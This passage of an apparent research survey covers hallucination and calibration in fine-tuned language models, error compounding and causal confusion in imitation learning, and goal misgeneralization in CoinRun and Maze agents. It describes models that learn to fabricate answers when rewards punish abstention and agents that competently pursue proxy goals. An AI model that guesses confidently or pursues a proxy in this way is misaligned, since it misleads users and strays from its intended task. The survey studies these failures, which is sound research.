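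A network whose output has drifted all the way to its best constant guess no longer uses its input, so it has broken down. But its output is predictable, and a classifier is usually less confident than it was on familiar inputs. For most of the shifts in this study, then, predictors do not become erratic and overconfident.

### What fine-tuned language models fall back on

Pretraining gives a language model a great deal of knowledge, which changes the source of the answer it falls back on when a question is unfamiliar. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) traced this fallback to the fine-tuning questions that the pretrained model lacked the knowledge to answer. Fine-tuning cannot easily teach the model to work out these answers, but the model can still reduce its loss by learning what sort of answer goes with unfamiliar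 questions. Kang and colleagues predicted that it would later give the same blind guess to other unfamiliar questions.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, with multiple-choice exam questions from the benchmark MMLU and trivia questions from TriviaQA. The pretrained model answered the questions first, to identify the unfamiliar ones. A TriviaQA question counted as unfamiliar if more than six of the model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. Several models were then fine-tuned, and the training treated the unfamiliar questions differently for each.

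| Training | Treatment of unfamiliar training questions | Tendency on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, MMLU | Target answers spread evenly over A to D | Each letter about equally likely |
| SFT, MMLU | Target answers half B and half C | B or C, about equally likely |
| SFT, TriviaQA | Correct answer as the target | Wrong answers |
| SFT, TriviaQA | "I don't know" as the target | "I don't know" |
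| RL, both | Abstaining earns −3, the same as a wrong answer | A guess |
| RL, both | Abstaining earns 0 | Abstains |

Another TriviaQA run used just as many "I don't know" targets but did not tie them to unfamiliar questions. The resulting model's answers did not vary with how familiar the question was. The effect of the "I don't know" targets therefore depended on which questions had them, not on how many did.

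The RL results follow from the rewards. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3, so an answer with probability p of being right earns

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

on average. For a blind guess among four options, p is 0.25 and the average is −1.75. That beats abstaining at −3 and loses to abstaining at 0. On trivia questions a blind guess is almost never right, but it still cannot do worse than −3. When abstaining earns 0, answering pays only if p is above 0.6.

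The unfamiliar questions in these experiments came from the same source as the fine-tuning questions and looked just like them, but the model lacked the knowledge to answer them. Kang, Wallace and colleagues distinguish such questions from inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, which they say tend to produce nonsense. The RL runs started from models that SFT had already taught to abstain on 40% or 50% of questions, so RL only had to strengthen or weaken a response learned through imitation.

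The researchers also trained reward models, which score answers and can supply the reward for RL. When the unfamiliar answers in the training data were all correct, the reward model learned to predict a high reward for any unfamiliar answer, and when they were all incorrect, it learned to predict a low one. If a reward model gives high scores to unfamiliar answers, RL will therefore reward the model being trained for making things up.

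One experiment compared two reward models for training Llama 2 to write short biographies and plot summaries. The ordinary one was trained on answers from GPT-3.5, many of which contained facts that Llama 2 could not check. The "conservative" one was trained on answers from Llama 2 itself, where unfamiliar claims were mostly false. After SFT alone, 47% of the facts in the biographies and 45% of those in the plot summaries were true. RL with the ordinary reward model raised these figures to 53% and 54%, and RL with the conservative one raised them to 64% and 80%. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog and its owner, a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward gave a vaguer answer about short films with puppets.

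In these experiments, both imitation (SFT) and RL taught the model a fairly predictable default response to unfamiliar inputs. Whether the model hedged, guessed or fabricated depended on the target answers in SFT and the rewards in RL, not on which method was used.

### Hallucination as a default

Fluent fabrications of this kind are usually called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would produce them even if the training text contained no errors. They prove that

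err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model outputs a falsehood, and err_iiv is the error rate when the model's probabilities are used to classify an equal mix of true and false statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of true and false statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which tends to be small after pretraining.

A person's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so |V| / |E| is tiny. If the model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, err_iiv is about 0.5 and err must be close to 1 unless δ is large. A model could avoid all errors by always replying "I don't know", but then it would no longer match the text it was trained on. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Hallucination can therefore occur without a shift between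 training and use. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as one of several causes, along with errors in the training text and problems too hard to compute.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages this. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. The Llama 2 rewards of +2, −3 and 0 correspond to a threshold of 0.6, since halving them gives +1, −1.5 and 0.

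As predicted, models trained by RL with right-or-wrong rewards rarely decline to answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 maths problems, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if they did not know. Every problem had an answer, so this reply never earned a reward. The researchers then tested the models on problems they had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. The models declined to answer at most 2% of them.

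The researchers repeated the training, but made 10% of the problems unanswerable and rewarded the models for declining them. Three of the four models then declined 73% to 90% of the unanswerable test problems. They also declined 70% to 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although the training contained only maths. The fourth model, the smallest, hardly changed on the maths problems. Accuracy on answerable maths problems fell by a few percentage points on most tests and by up to 10 on one. The researchers tested answerable questions only in maths, so the models may also have begun to decline factual questions they could have answered.

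Such fabrication doesn't fit clearly into either type of failure. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. The dates look like random guesses, but the model answered every time. If the intended task is to answer when possible and otherwise admit ignorance, the three models that learned to decline appear to have been capable of it already, because a little extra training was enough. By the behavioural test, one could then say that they had learned the wrong goal of always answering. But always answering was also the best way to earn the reward they trained on, so the fault lies in the reward and not in how the models generalised from it.

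### How RL changes calibration

A model's uncertainty can also show up as a lower probability on its answer. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before RL and less well calibrated afterwards.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether this holds for open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even small ones. Models with further training were often overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the one that had also been trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

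One explanation for good calibration is that likelihood training penalises miscalibration. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence would reduce its loss, and this change is easy enough that training should produce it. The argument requires that the questions resemble the training data and that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. A chain of thought breaks the second condition, and base models that reasoned step by step through maths problems were badly calibrated. They were underconfident because their most common answer was nearly always right but many individual attempts gave different answers.

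Overconfidence can also begin before RL. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), the probabilities of two families of open models became more extreme at every stage of training, starting with SFT. DPO and RL then greatly increased the number of confident errors. In the Tülu 3 family, their share reached 2.79% after RL, nearly ten times the base model's. Reward models may be one cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier work in which they often favoured confident answers, whether or not the answers were right. The chat format also contributes. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

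In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared SFT, DPO and RL on identical data. Their starting model, Alibaba's open Qwen3-4B, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.163 over seven tasks. SFT reduced it to 0.034, DPO to 0.117 and RL to 0.135. The starting model had already been through RL, so the result shows that SFT can repair overconfidence and that more RL largely leaves it in place. Xie and colleagues attribute RL's small improvement to better accuracy rather than more realistic confidence.

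They also built a system that looks up information whenever the model's confidence falls below a chosen threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to only 31%, because the model was nearly always either very sure or very unsure. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

Those tests used the same tasks as the training. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) also tested models on datasets not used in training. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 examples from one dataset of safe and unsafe prompts and tested them on another, XSTest.

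| Model size | Training | Share of wrong answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | SFT | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1.7B | RL | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| 4B | SFT | 0.138 | 0.083 |
| 4B | RL | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| 8B | SFT | 0.132 | 0.068 |
| 8B | RL | 0.138 | 0.135 |

A model that is always completely certain has an expected calibration error (ECE) equal to its share of wrong answers. The RL-trained models' ECE is very close to their share of wrong answers, so their confidence is almost no help in spotting mistakes. On unfamiliar commonsense questions, the largest RL-trained model had an ECE of 0.049, close to SFT's 0.043, but only because it made few mistakes.

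This comparison favours SFT in one respect, because the RL-trained models reasoned before answering, the SFT models did not, and Yaldiz and colleagues measured confidence only at the final answer. In a separate experiment on the starting models, they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in at least 92% of cases and was again almost certain. The probability of the final answer therefore mainly reflects whether it follows from the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is right. The starting models were also already extremely overconfident, so RL had almost no examples of appropriate doubt to reinforce.

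RL can add to such overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models with an ECE above 0.3 on maths problems became still more confident during RL. SFT is only a partial remedy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a form of SFT designed to improve calibration, which cut the ECE from 0.344 to 0.142 on familiar kinds of questions and from 0.469 to 0.255 on unfamiliar ones. But on the unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. The training lowered the model's confidence overall without improving its ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

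Calibration, like abstaining, depends a lot on the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards on three small models. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfidence, while rewards based on the Brier score produced good calibration. The Brier score is a squared error, so if an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.3 for claiming certainty and 0.21, the lowest possible, for stating 0.7. A reward for correctness alone is the same whatever confidence the model states.

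## Experiments on policies trained by imitation

One mistake can take a cloned policy into situations the expert never met, which is the main reason to expect it to break down. Experiments confirm that this happens, but have also produced imitators that behave consistently, and sometimes competently, while doing the wrong thing.

### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the T²ε bound on a cloned policy's extra loss over T steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives an informal derivation. Suppose that a policy on the expert's path makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and that after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. Adding this up over all steps gives

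expected mistakes = Σₜ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1) = T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T) / ε.

If εT is small, the expected number of mistakes is close to εT²/2, because the policy slips at some point with a probability of about εT, and on average half of the task remains when it does. With ε at 0.01 and T at 100, the exact formula gives about 37 mistakes. The approximation gives 50, which is too high because εT puts the probability of a slip at 100% instead of 63%. A policy that returned to the expert's path after every slip would make one mistake on average.

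| ε | T | Expected mistakes without recovery | Expected mistakes with immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37.2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 114.3 | 2 |

Real tasks usually lie between these extremes. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a policy errs with probability ε in the states it reaches by itself, its extra loss is at most uTε. This bound grows in proportion to T when u is small because the expert could recover within a few steps. But if one wrong action ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound then grows quadratically.

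Recovery therefore requires a forgiving task and a policy that has learned what to do after a mistake. Ordinary cloning doesn't teach a policy to recover unless the expert also makes mistakes and corrects them. DAGGER does, because the expert labels the states the learner reached with the right actions. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that even with methods of this kind, the loss on some tasks grows quadratically with the episode length T. If the learner is given a model of how the world responds to its actions, the loss can be kept from growing faster than T^1.5.

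The same paper also weakens the original evidence. Ross and Bagnell illustrated quadratic growth with a task and an assumed learner that errs with probability ε, but an actual behaviour-cloning algorithm would solve that task perfectly after one demonstration.

### When longer tasks are no harder

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training the policy with log-loss can remove the extra dependence on the task's length. Log-loss is the negative of the log-likelihood that imitation training usually maximises.

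The older analysis measures the average error per step and multiplies it by T to cover a whole run. Log-loss adds up over the steps of a demonstration, so it measures how probable the policy finds the demonstration as a whole. Suppose a policy's runs match the expert's from beginning to end in all but a small share of cases. In those cases it can lose at most R, the largest total reward available in a run, so there is no reason to multiply by T again. If training chooses among |Π| candidate policies using n demonstrations, the bounds on the lost reward are, up to constant factors,

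older analysis: R · T · log|Π| / n

log-loss analysis: R · log|Π| / n.

Suppose there are a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and a task of 100 steps with a reward of up to 1 per step. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, and the maximum total reward, R, is 100. Ignoring constants, the older bound on the loss is 138, which exceeds R and so guarantees nothing. The new bound is 1.4. The loss can still grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, because R does here, but researchers had previously proved such slow growth only for methods that consult the expert during training.

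The result holds only if one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks usually do. Otherwise, each step becomes a separate learning problem and the factor T returns. Finally, the expert must always act the same way in the same state. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable, although Foster and colleagues identify conditions under which it does not occur.

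They tested the prediction by cloning RL-trained experts on a simulated two-legged walker and on the Atari game BeamRider, using tasks of different lengths. After they rescaled the rewards to make the lengths comparable, the gap between clone and expert did not grow with task length, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. Small text-generation experiments gave broadly similar but less clear results.

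A long task is therefore not enough to make an imitator break down. But these guarantees apply only when the policy acts in the same environment as the expert and starts from the same kinds of situation. They cover the drift that a policy causes by its own mistakes, but not changes to the environment.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

A robot that sets the force of a motor will nearly always deviate slightly from what the expert would have done, whereas a chess program can choose exactly the expert's move. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these deviations can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if a deviation of 0.001 grew by 10% at every step, it would reach almost 14 after 100 steps.

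Their theorem applies even when the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast, and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. The learner sees only demonstrations and does not know how the system responds to its actions. If the learned policy is also smooth, and either has no randomness or has the same randomness in every state, its error when it acts is exponentially larger on some tasks than its error on the expert's data.

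Errors can grow even in a system where disturbances die away. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations are not enough to determine which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly. A policy that imitates the expert well destabilises one of the two systems.

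Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind. Ordinary behaviour cloning drifted badly off course. Applying no control or random control produced larger errors at first, but they did not build up, and both eventually did better than every learned policy. The best learned policies were those that commit to four or eight actions at a time.

Such policies fall outside the theorem because they do not choose each action from the current state alone. Diffusion policies also fall outside it because they produce an action by gradually refining random noise, and can therefore vary their randomness from state to state. Ordinary cloning can also avoid exponential error growth if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states. The walker that Foster and colleagues cloned also has continuous actions, but its errors did not grow with the length of the task, so exponential growth is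 a worst case.

### What the drift looks like

The bounds measure lost reward, not what a policy does after it leaves the expert's path. Ross and colleagues observed such behavior in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the results of its actions. The learner was a linear model that used a description of the screen to choose which buttons to press. The score was the distance Mario covered in a stage, which was about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

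The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations contained no examples of escaping one at close range. Adding more demonstrations did not help, because they lacked such examples too. With DAGGER, the learner got stuck during training, was given the action the expert would take there, and learned to free itself. Its average distance rose to as much as 3,030.

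In the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, the cloned driver fell off just as often after training on more laps of human driving, because the laps were all much alike. After 15 rounds of DAGGER, the driver never fell off.

Both results are clear breakdowns, and both are consistent with the imitator having reached states for which it had no examples. Such states did little harm in a third test, where Ross and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten words letter by letter, with its guess at the previous letter as part of the input. Ordinary imitation got 83.6% of letters right and DAGGER 85.5%. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, because the model still sees the image of the next letter.

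### Causal confusion

Some imitators fail because they learn the wrong reason for the expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In recordings of a human driver, the light reliably accompanies braking, so a policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. When that policy drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never brakes. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to learn to react to a pedestrian in the road instead.

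de Haan and colleagues tested this idea on two control tasks and three Atari games. They trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations and gave one policy in each pair an extra piece of information, the previous action. In the games it appeared as a small number on the screen. All the policies learned to predict the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they had not seen. With enough demonstrations, the policies without the extra information came close to the expert's score. The others needed many more demonstrations or never got there. In Pong, the policy with the extra information was better at predicting the expert's actions and worse at playing.

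Measurements from MountainCar, one of the control tasks, show why a policy might rely on the previous action. That action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action. The two variables that determined the expert's next action shared 0.707 and 0.377 bits with it, so the previous action, though misleading, was a better predictor than one of the real causes.

Driving policies show the same pattern without any deliberately added clue. De Haan and colleagues reprint 2019 results by Dequan Wang and colleagues from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the car's recent path as part of its input and the other did not. Lower perplexity means that a policy predicts the demonstrations better.

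| Input | Perplexity on unseen demonstrations | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy that was worse at predicting the expert drove better on every measure, although the collision figures varied widely. A developer who checked only the prediction score would therefore have chosen the worse driver.

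Demonstrations alone may not reveal which inputs are misleading, so de Haan and colleagues used a little extra feedback. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then tried different subsets in the environment and kept those that earned the most reward. On MountainCar and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, tens of trial runs were enough to find the true causes of the demonstrated actions. The same network did significantly worse with every input switched on.

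The paper also tests GAIL, an imitation method that lets the learner act during training and pushes its behaviour to resemble the demonstrations. On Hopper, GAIL learned about equally well with and without the misleading clue, although it needed about 1,500 runs. This suggests that causal confusion comes from learning only in the expert's states, not from imitation itself.

### Copycat policies

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies the most common form of this confusion, in which a policy learns to repeat its last action. In a demonstration where a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green, the rule "repeat the previous action" predicts every action correctly except the switch from brake to throttle. A policy that sees two successive camera images can easily learn this rule, because the difference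 between the images reveals what the driver was doing. When the policy itself drives, it keeps repeating the brake action and never sets off.

Wen and colleagues cloned RL-trained experts on six simulated robots. They hid the robots' velocities, so a policy needed at least two successive observations to work out how a robot was moving. To detect whether a policy was copying its own past actions, they trained a small network to predict its next action from its previous nine. On all six robots, the clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's. For the humanoid, the prediction error for the clone was less than a thirtieth of that for the expert. Clones whose actions were more predictable, relative to the expert's, tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward.

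Some of the policies trained by imitation broke down visibly. A two-legged walker kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some policies trained to imitate a running robot called HalfCheetah never started to move.

To discourage copying, the researchers trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal signals, and trained the policy to make this difficult. The table gives the average reward per run.

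| Robot | Clone, one observation | Clone, two observations | Clone with copying discouraged | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |

Adding the second observation helped on five of the six robots, so extra information does not always make an imitator worse. But discouraging copying helped on all six. On Hopper, a simpler version of this remedy raised the clone's reward from 293 to 683, even though its error in predicting the expert's next action grew more than tenfold. On the humanoid, even the improved clone performed far worse than the expert, so copying cannot explain the whole gap.

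The cloned Mario policy may also have learned to copy its own previous actions, since its input included the last six. A policy that does this would keep pressing "right" against an obstacle and stay stuck. Ross and colleagues attribute the failure to missing examples, but both causes could have contributed.

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, found copycats in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained policies on 100 hours of driving, in which the controls barely changed from one moment to the next about 69% of the time. They tested the policies on 25 routes in four kinds of weather. In dense traffic in the training town, a policy that saw only the current image completed 13.1 runs on average, and one that also saw the six previous images completed 34.1.

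In many of its failures, the second policy stopped for an obstacle, did not start again even when the way was clear, and ran out of time. In another case, it drove through an intersection and failed to stop behind a vehicle.

The researchers then tested directly whether the policy was copying. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, and replaced all the earlier images with copies of the current one. This made the car appear to be standing still, but the road ahead was the same. In 40.88% of cases, the policy switched to stopping, although nothing in the scene required it.

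To fix this, they trained the part of the network that handles earlier images to predict only how the action should change. This reduced the share of such switches to 16.18% and raised the number of completed runs to 52.0, compared with 42.7 for DAGGER. In weather absent from the training data, the new policy completed 19.0 runs, compared with 6.0 for the ordinary one.

### A goal or a shortcut?

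A copycat policy makes the same mistake every time it faces the same situation, so its error-incoherence would be close to 0. If consistency were enough for a policy to have a goal, copycats would be strong evidence that imitators pursue wrong goals.

A shortcut is a better description. "Repeat the last action" is a fixed rule, like those that define a device in the agents-and-devices test. The rule does not lead to any particular outcome. It keeps a stationary car stationary and a moving car moving, so no single goal, such as reaching a place, saving time or avoiding other cars, explains both. The same is true of the policy that waits for the brake light, since it does nothing to turn the light on or keep it off. Because these policies also earn little reward, the test would probably classify their failures as breakdowns.

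The behavioural test is less conclusive. De Haan and colleagues trained a network with different inputs switched off. It seems capable of the intended task, because tens of trial runs were enough to find a setting in which it performed well. But repeating an action hardly counts as a non-trivial task.

These failures can be harmful even if they are breakdowns. A robot that breaks down by standing still may do no harm beyond lost time, but the CARLA policy that failed to stop was moving when it failed and could still steer and follow a route. The argument that breakdowns are safer than wrong goals is strongest for systems that come to rest when they fail.

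### Gopher's unnecessary question

The language model Gopher is a better example of an imitator with a wrong goal. When prompted to add 6 and 2, it output "What's 6?" before giving the sum. Shah and colleagues had given it ten worked examples in which the computer asks the user for the two unknowns in an expression such as x + y − 3 and then gives the answer. All ten examples fit both the rule "ask for whatever is unknown, then answer" and the rule "ask at least one question, then answer."

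The researchers tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. At each turn they compared the probability that the model would continue with a question or with an answer. It tended to ask once when there was one unknown and three times when there were three, so it had learned more than a fixed pattern of two questions. With no unknowns, it still tended to ask a question. In one case it asked about 6, and after the user replied "6", it gave the correct sum, 8. It also correctly worked out 9 − 8 after asking for the value of 8, and −5 + 2 after asking for the value of 2.

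The instructions at the top of the prompt should have prevented this, because they described a computer that asks for the values of unknown variables and gives the result once all values are known. The examples apparently influenced the model more than the instructions did.

Unlike the copycats, Gopher remained competent at the task. It picked a number from the expression, asked about it in the right form, used the reply and usually calculated correctly. Since it could do the sum immediately after the needless question, it could have done so without asking. Gopher had no RL training, so goal misgeneralization, as Shah and colleagues define it, does not require rewards.

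"Ask before answering" may be more a habit than a goal. It is a simple rule, and nobody has shown that Gopher would make an extra effort to ask a question if the user made that difficult. Gopher also learned differently from the cloned policies. It picked up the rule from ten examples in its prompt, which did not change its weights, using abilities it had acquired by imitating text. Shah and colleagues designed the task to produce this failure, so the example shows that an imitator can fail this way, but not how often imitators do.

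## Experiments on reinforcement learning agents that pursue the wrong goal

Most of the experimental evidence for competent pursuit of a wrong goal comes from RL agents in simple video games and mazes. In nearly all of these experiments, an agent can earn about the same reward during training by pursuing either of two goals. The researchers then change the environment so that the two goals require different actions, and watch what the agent does.

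### Procgen

Such an experiment needs an agent that keeps its skills in new surroundings. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games that tests for this ability. The games are procedurally generated, meaning that a program creates each level at random, varying the layout, the graphics, and where and when enemies appear. The agent sees the game as an image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions. Because the program can produce practically endless levels, researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others.

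Variety in the training levels matters because RL agents readily memorise. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, the agents mastered the first several but did badly once the levels came in a random order. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so the failures they found were probably not caused by too few levels.

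Procgen's standard tests use new levels that follow the same rules as the training levels. Langosco and colleagues instead changed the rules between training and testing.

### CoinRun

In the Procgen game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past chasms, saws and moving enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to a random reachable place, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level. The agent kept its skills when the coin moved, but Langosco and colleagues show in their slides that a CoinRun agent breaks down when the contrast of the images changes.

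Counting the coins an agent collects is not enough to identify this failure. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent still got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50% of levels, because the coin often lies on the way. The researchers suggest that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid enemies and other hazards.

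Watching the agent play was more informative. In one level, it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, even though the coin was visible a short distance behind. In another, it stayed on the left, in front of some monsters, and didn't reach the coin or the end of the level. So an agent that usually pursues the wrong goal competently can still get stuck in particular levels.

Armstrong and colleagues work partly for Aligned AI, a company with a proprietary method for correcting such failures. After a person indicated which of two candidate goals was the right one, an agent trained with this method got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Success at getting the coin thus ranges only from about 55% of levels for a program that ignores the coin to about 72% for an agent trained to seek it.

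Shah and colleagues tested the coin's influence more directly by making it invisible. Their agent's reward stayed nearly the same, which suggests it had been hitting the coin by accident. They used a different RL algorithm from Langosco and colleagues and a network with memory, so the result does not depend on one design. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the agent reached the end without hitting the coin slightly less often than expected if the coin were invisible, so the coin may still have had a weak influence.

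*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a formal definition of intention to this agent. If the agent went right to get the coin, it should behave differently once the coin is guaranteed. Its behavior does not change, so by this definition it never intended to get the coin, even in the training levels where it always did. An agent trained with coins in many places passes the test, because it stops heading for the end of the level when a coin lies directly in front of it.

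### Two proxies in one network

"Go to the end of the level" is only one description of what the CoinRun agent learned. In training, moving right, heading for the end wall and heading for the coin's usual position all took the agent to the same place. Langosco and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities and found that two parts of the agent had learned different things.

They had trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL algorithm in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training uses this estimate to measure whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In this agent, the actor and the critic shared the layers that processed the image, which made up most of the network, and each had its own final layers.

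To find out what the critic's value estimates depended on, the researchers gave it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also calculated which pixels affected the estimates most, and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

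Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The actor kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An actor pursuing the critic's highest estimate should have stopped there or come back. They conclude that the actor had learned "move right" and the critic "move to the wall", and that neither had learned "move to the coin".

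This result makes it harder to say that a trained network has a single goal. Only the actor controls what the agent does, so "move right" is the better description of its behaviour. But the critic guides the actor's training, so its errors could shape what the agent learned next if it kept learning in the new environment. Someone who examined only the critic would predict the wrong behaviour.

Unfamiliar images and habit could also explain the result of the permeable-wall test. During training, an episode ended when the agent reached the coin, so neither the actor nor the critic had any experience of what lay beyond the wall. The critic's low estimates there may reflect unfamiliar images rather than a preference for the wall, and the actor may simply have kept pressing "right" out of habit. Such a habit would be closer to a device's fixed rule than to a goal. But habit alone cannot explain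 how the agent avoids enemies and chasms in levels it has never seen.

### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues found a similar failure in Maze, another Procgen game, where a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese in a random place, the agent ignored it and went to the top right corner.

They also trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a larger square region at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the agent trained with a five-by-five region. They collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the agent had to choose at some point between the route to the cheese and the route to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. In some mazes, it reached neither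 the cheese nor the corner.

The agent's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable. A simple statistical model based on three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time about whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. For a given walking distance, the agent was more likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance to it was shorter. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

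The researchers then looked inside the network for signs of these goals. About halfway through its layers, the network turns the image into 128 grids of numbers, called channels. In 11 of them, high values marked the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes divide. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

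The researchers could also redirect the agent without retraining it. When they raised one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the network, the agent often walked to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work for every place, and it worked less well the farther the target was from the path to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than any of these edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

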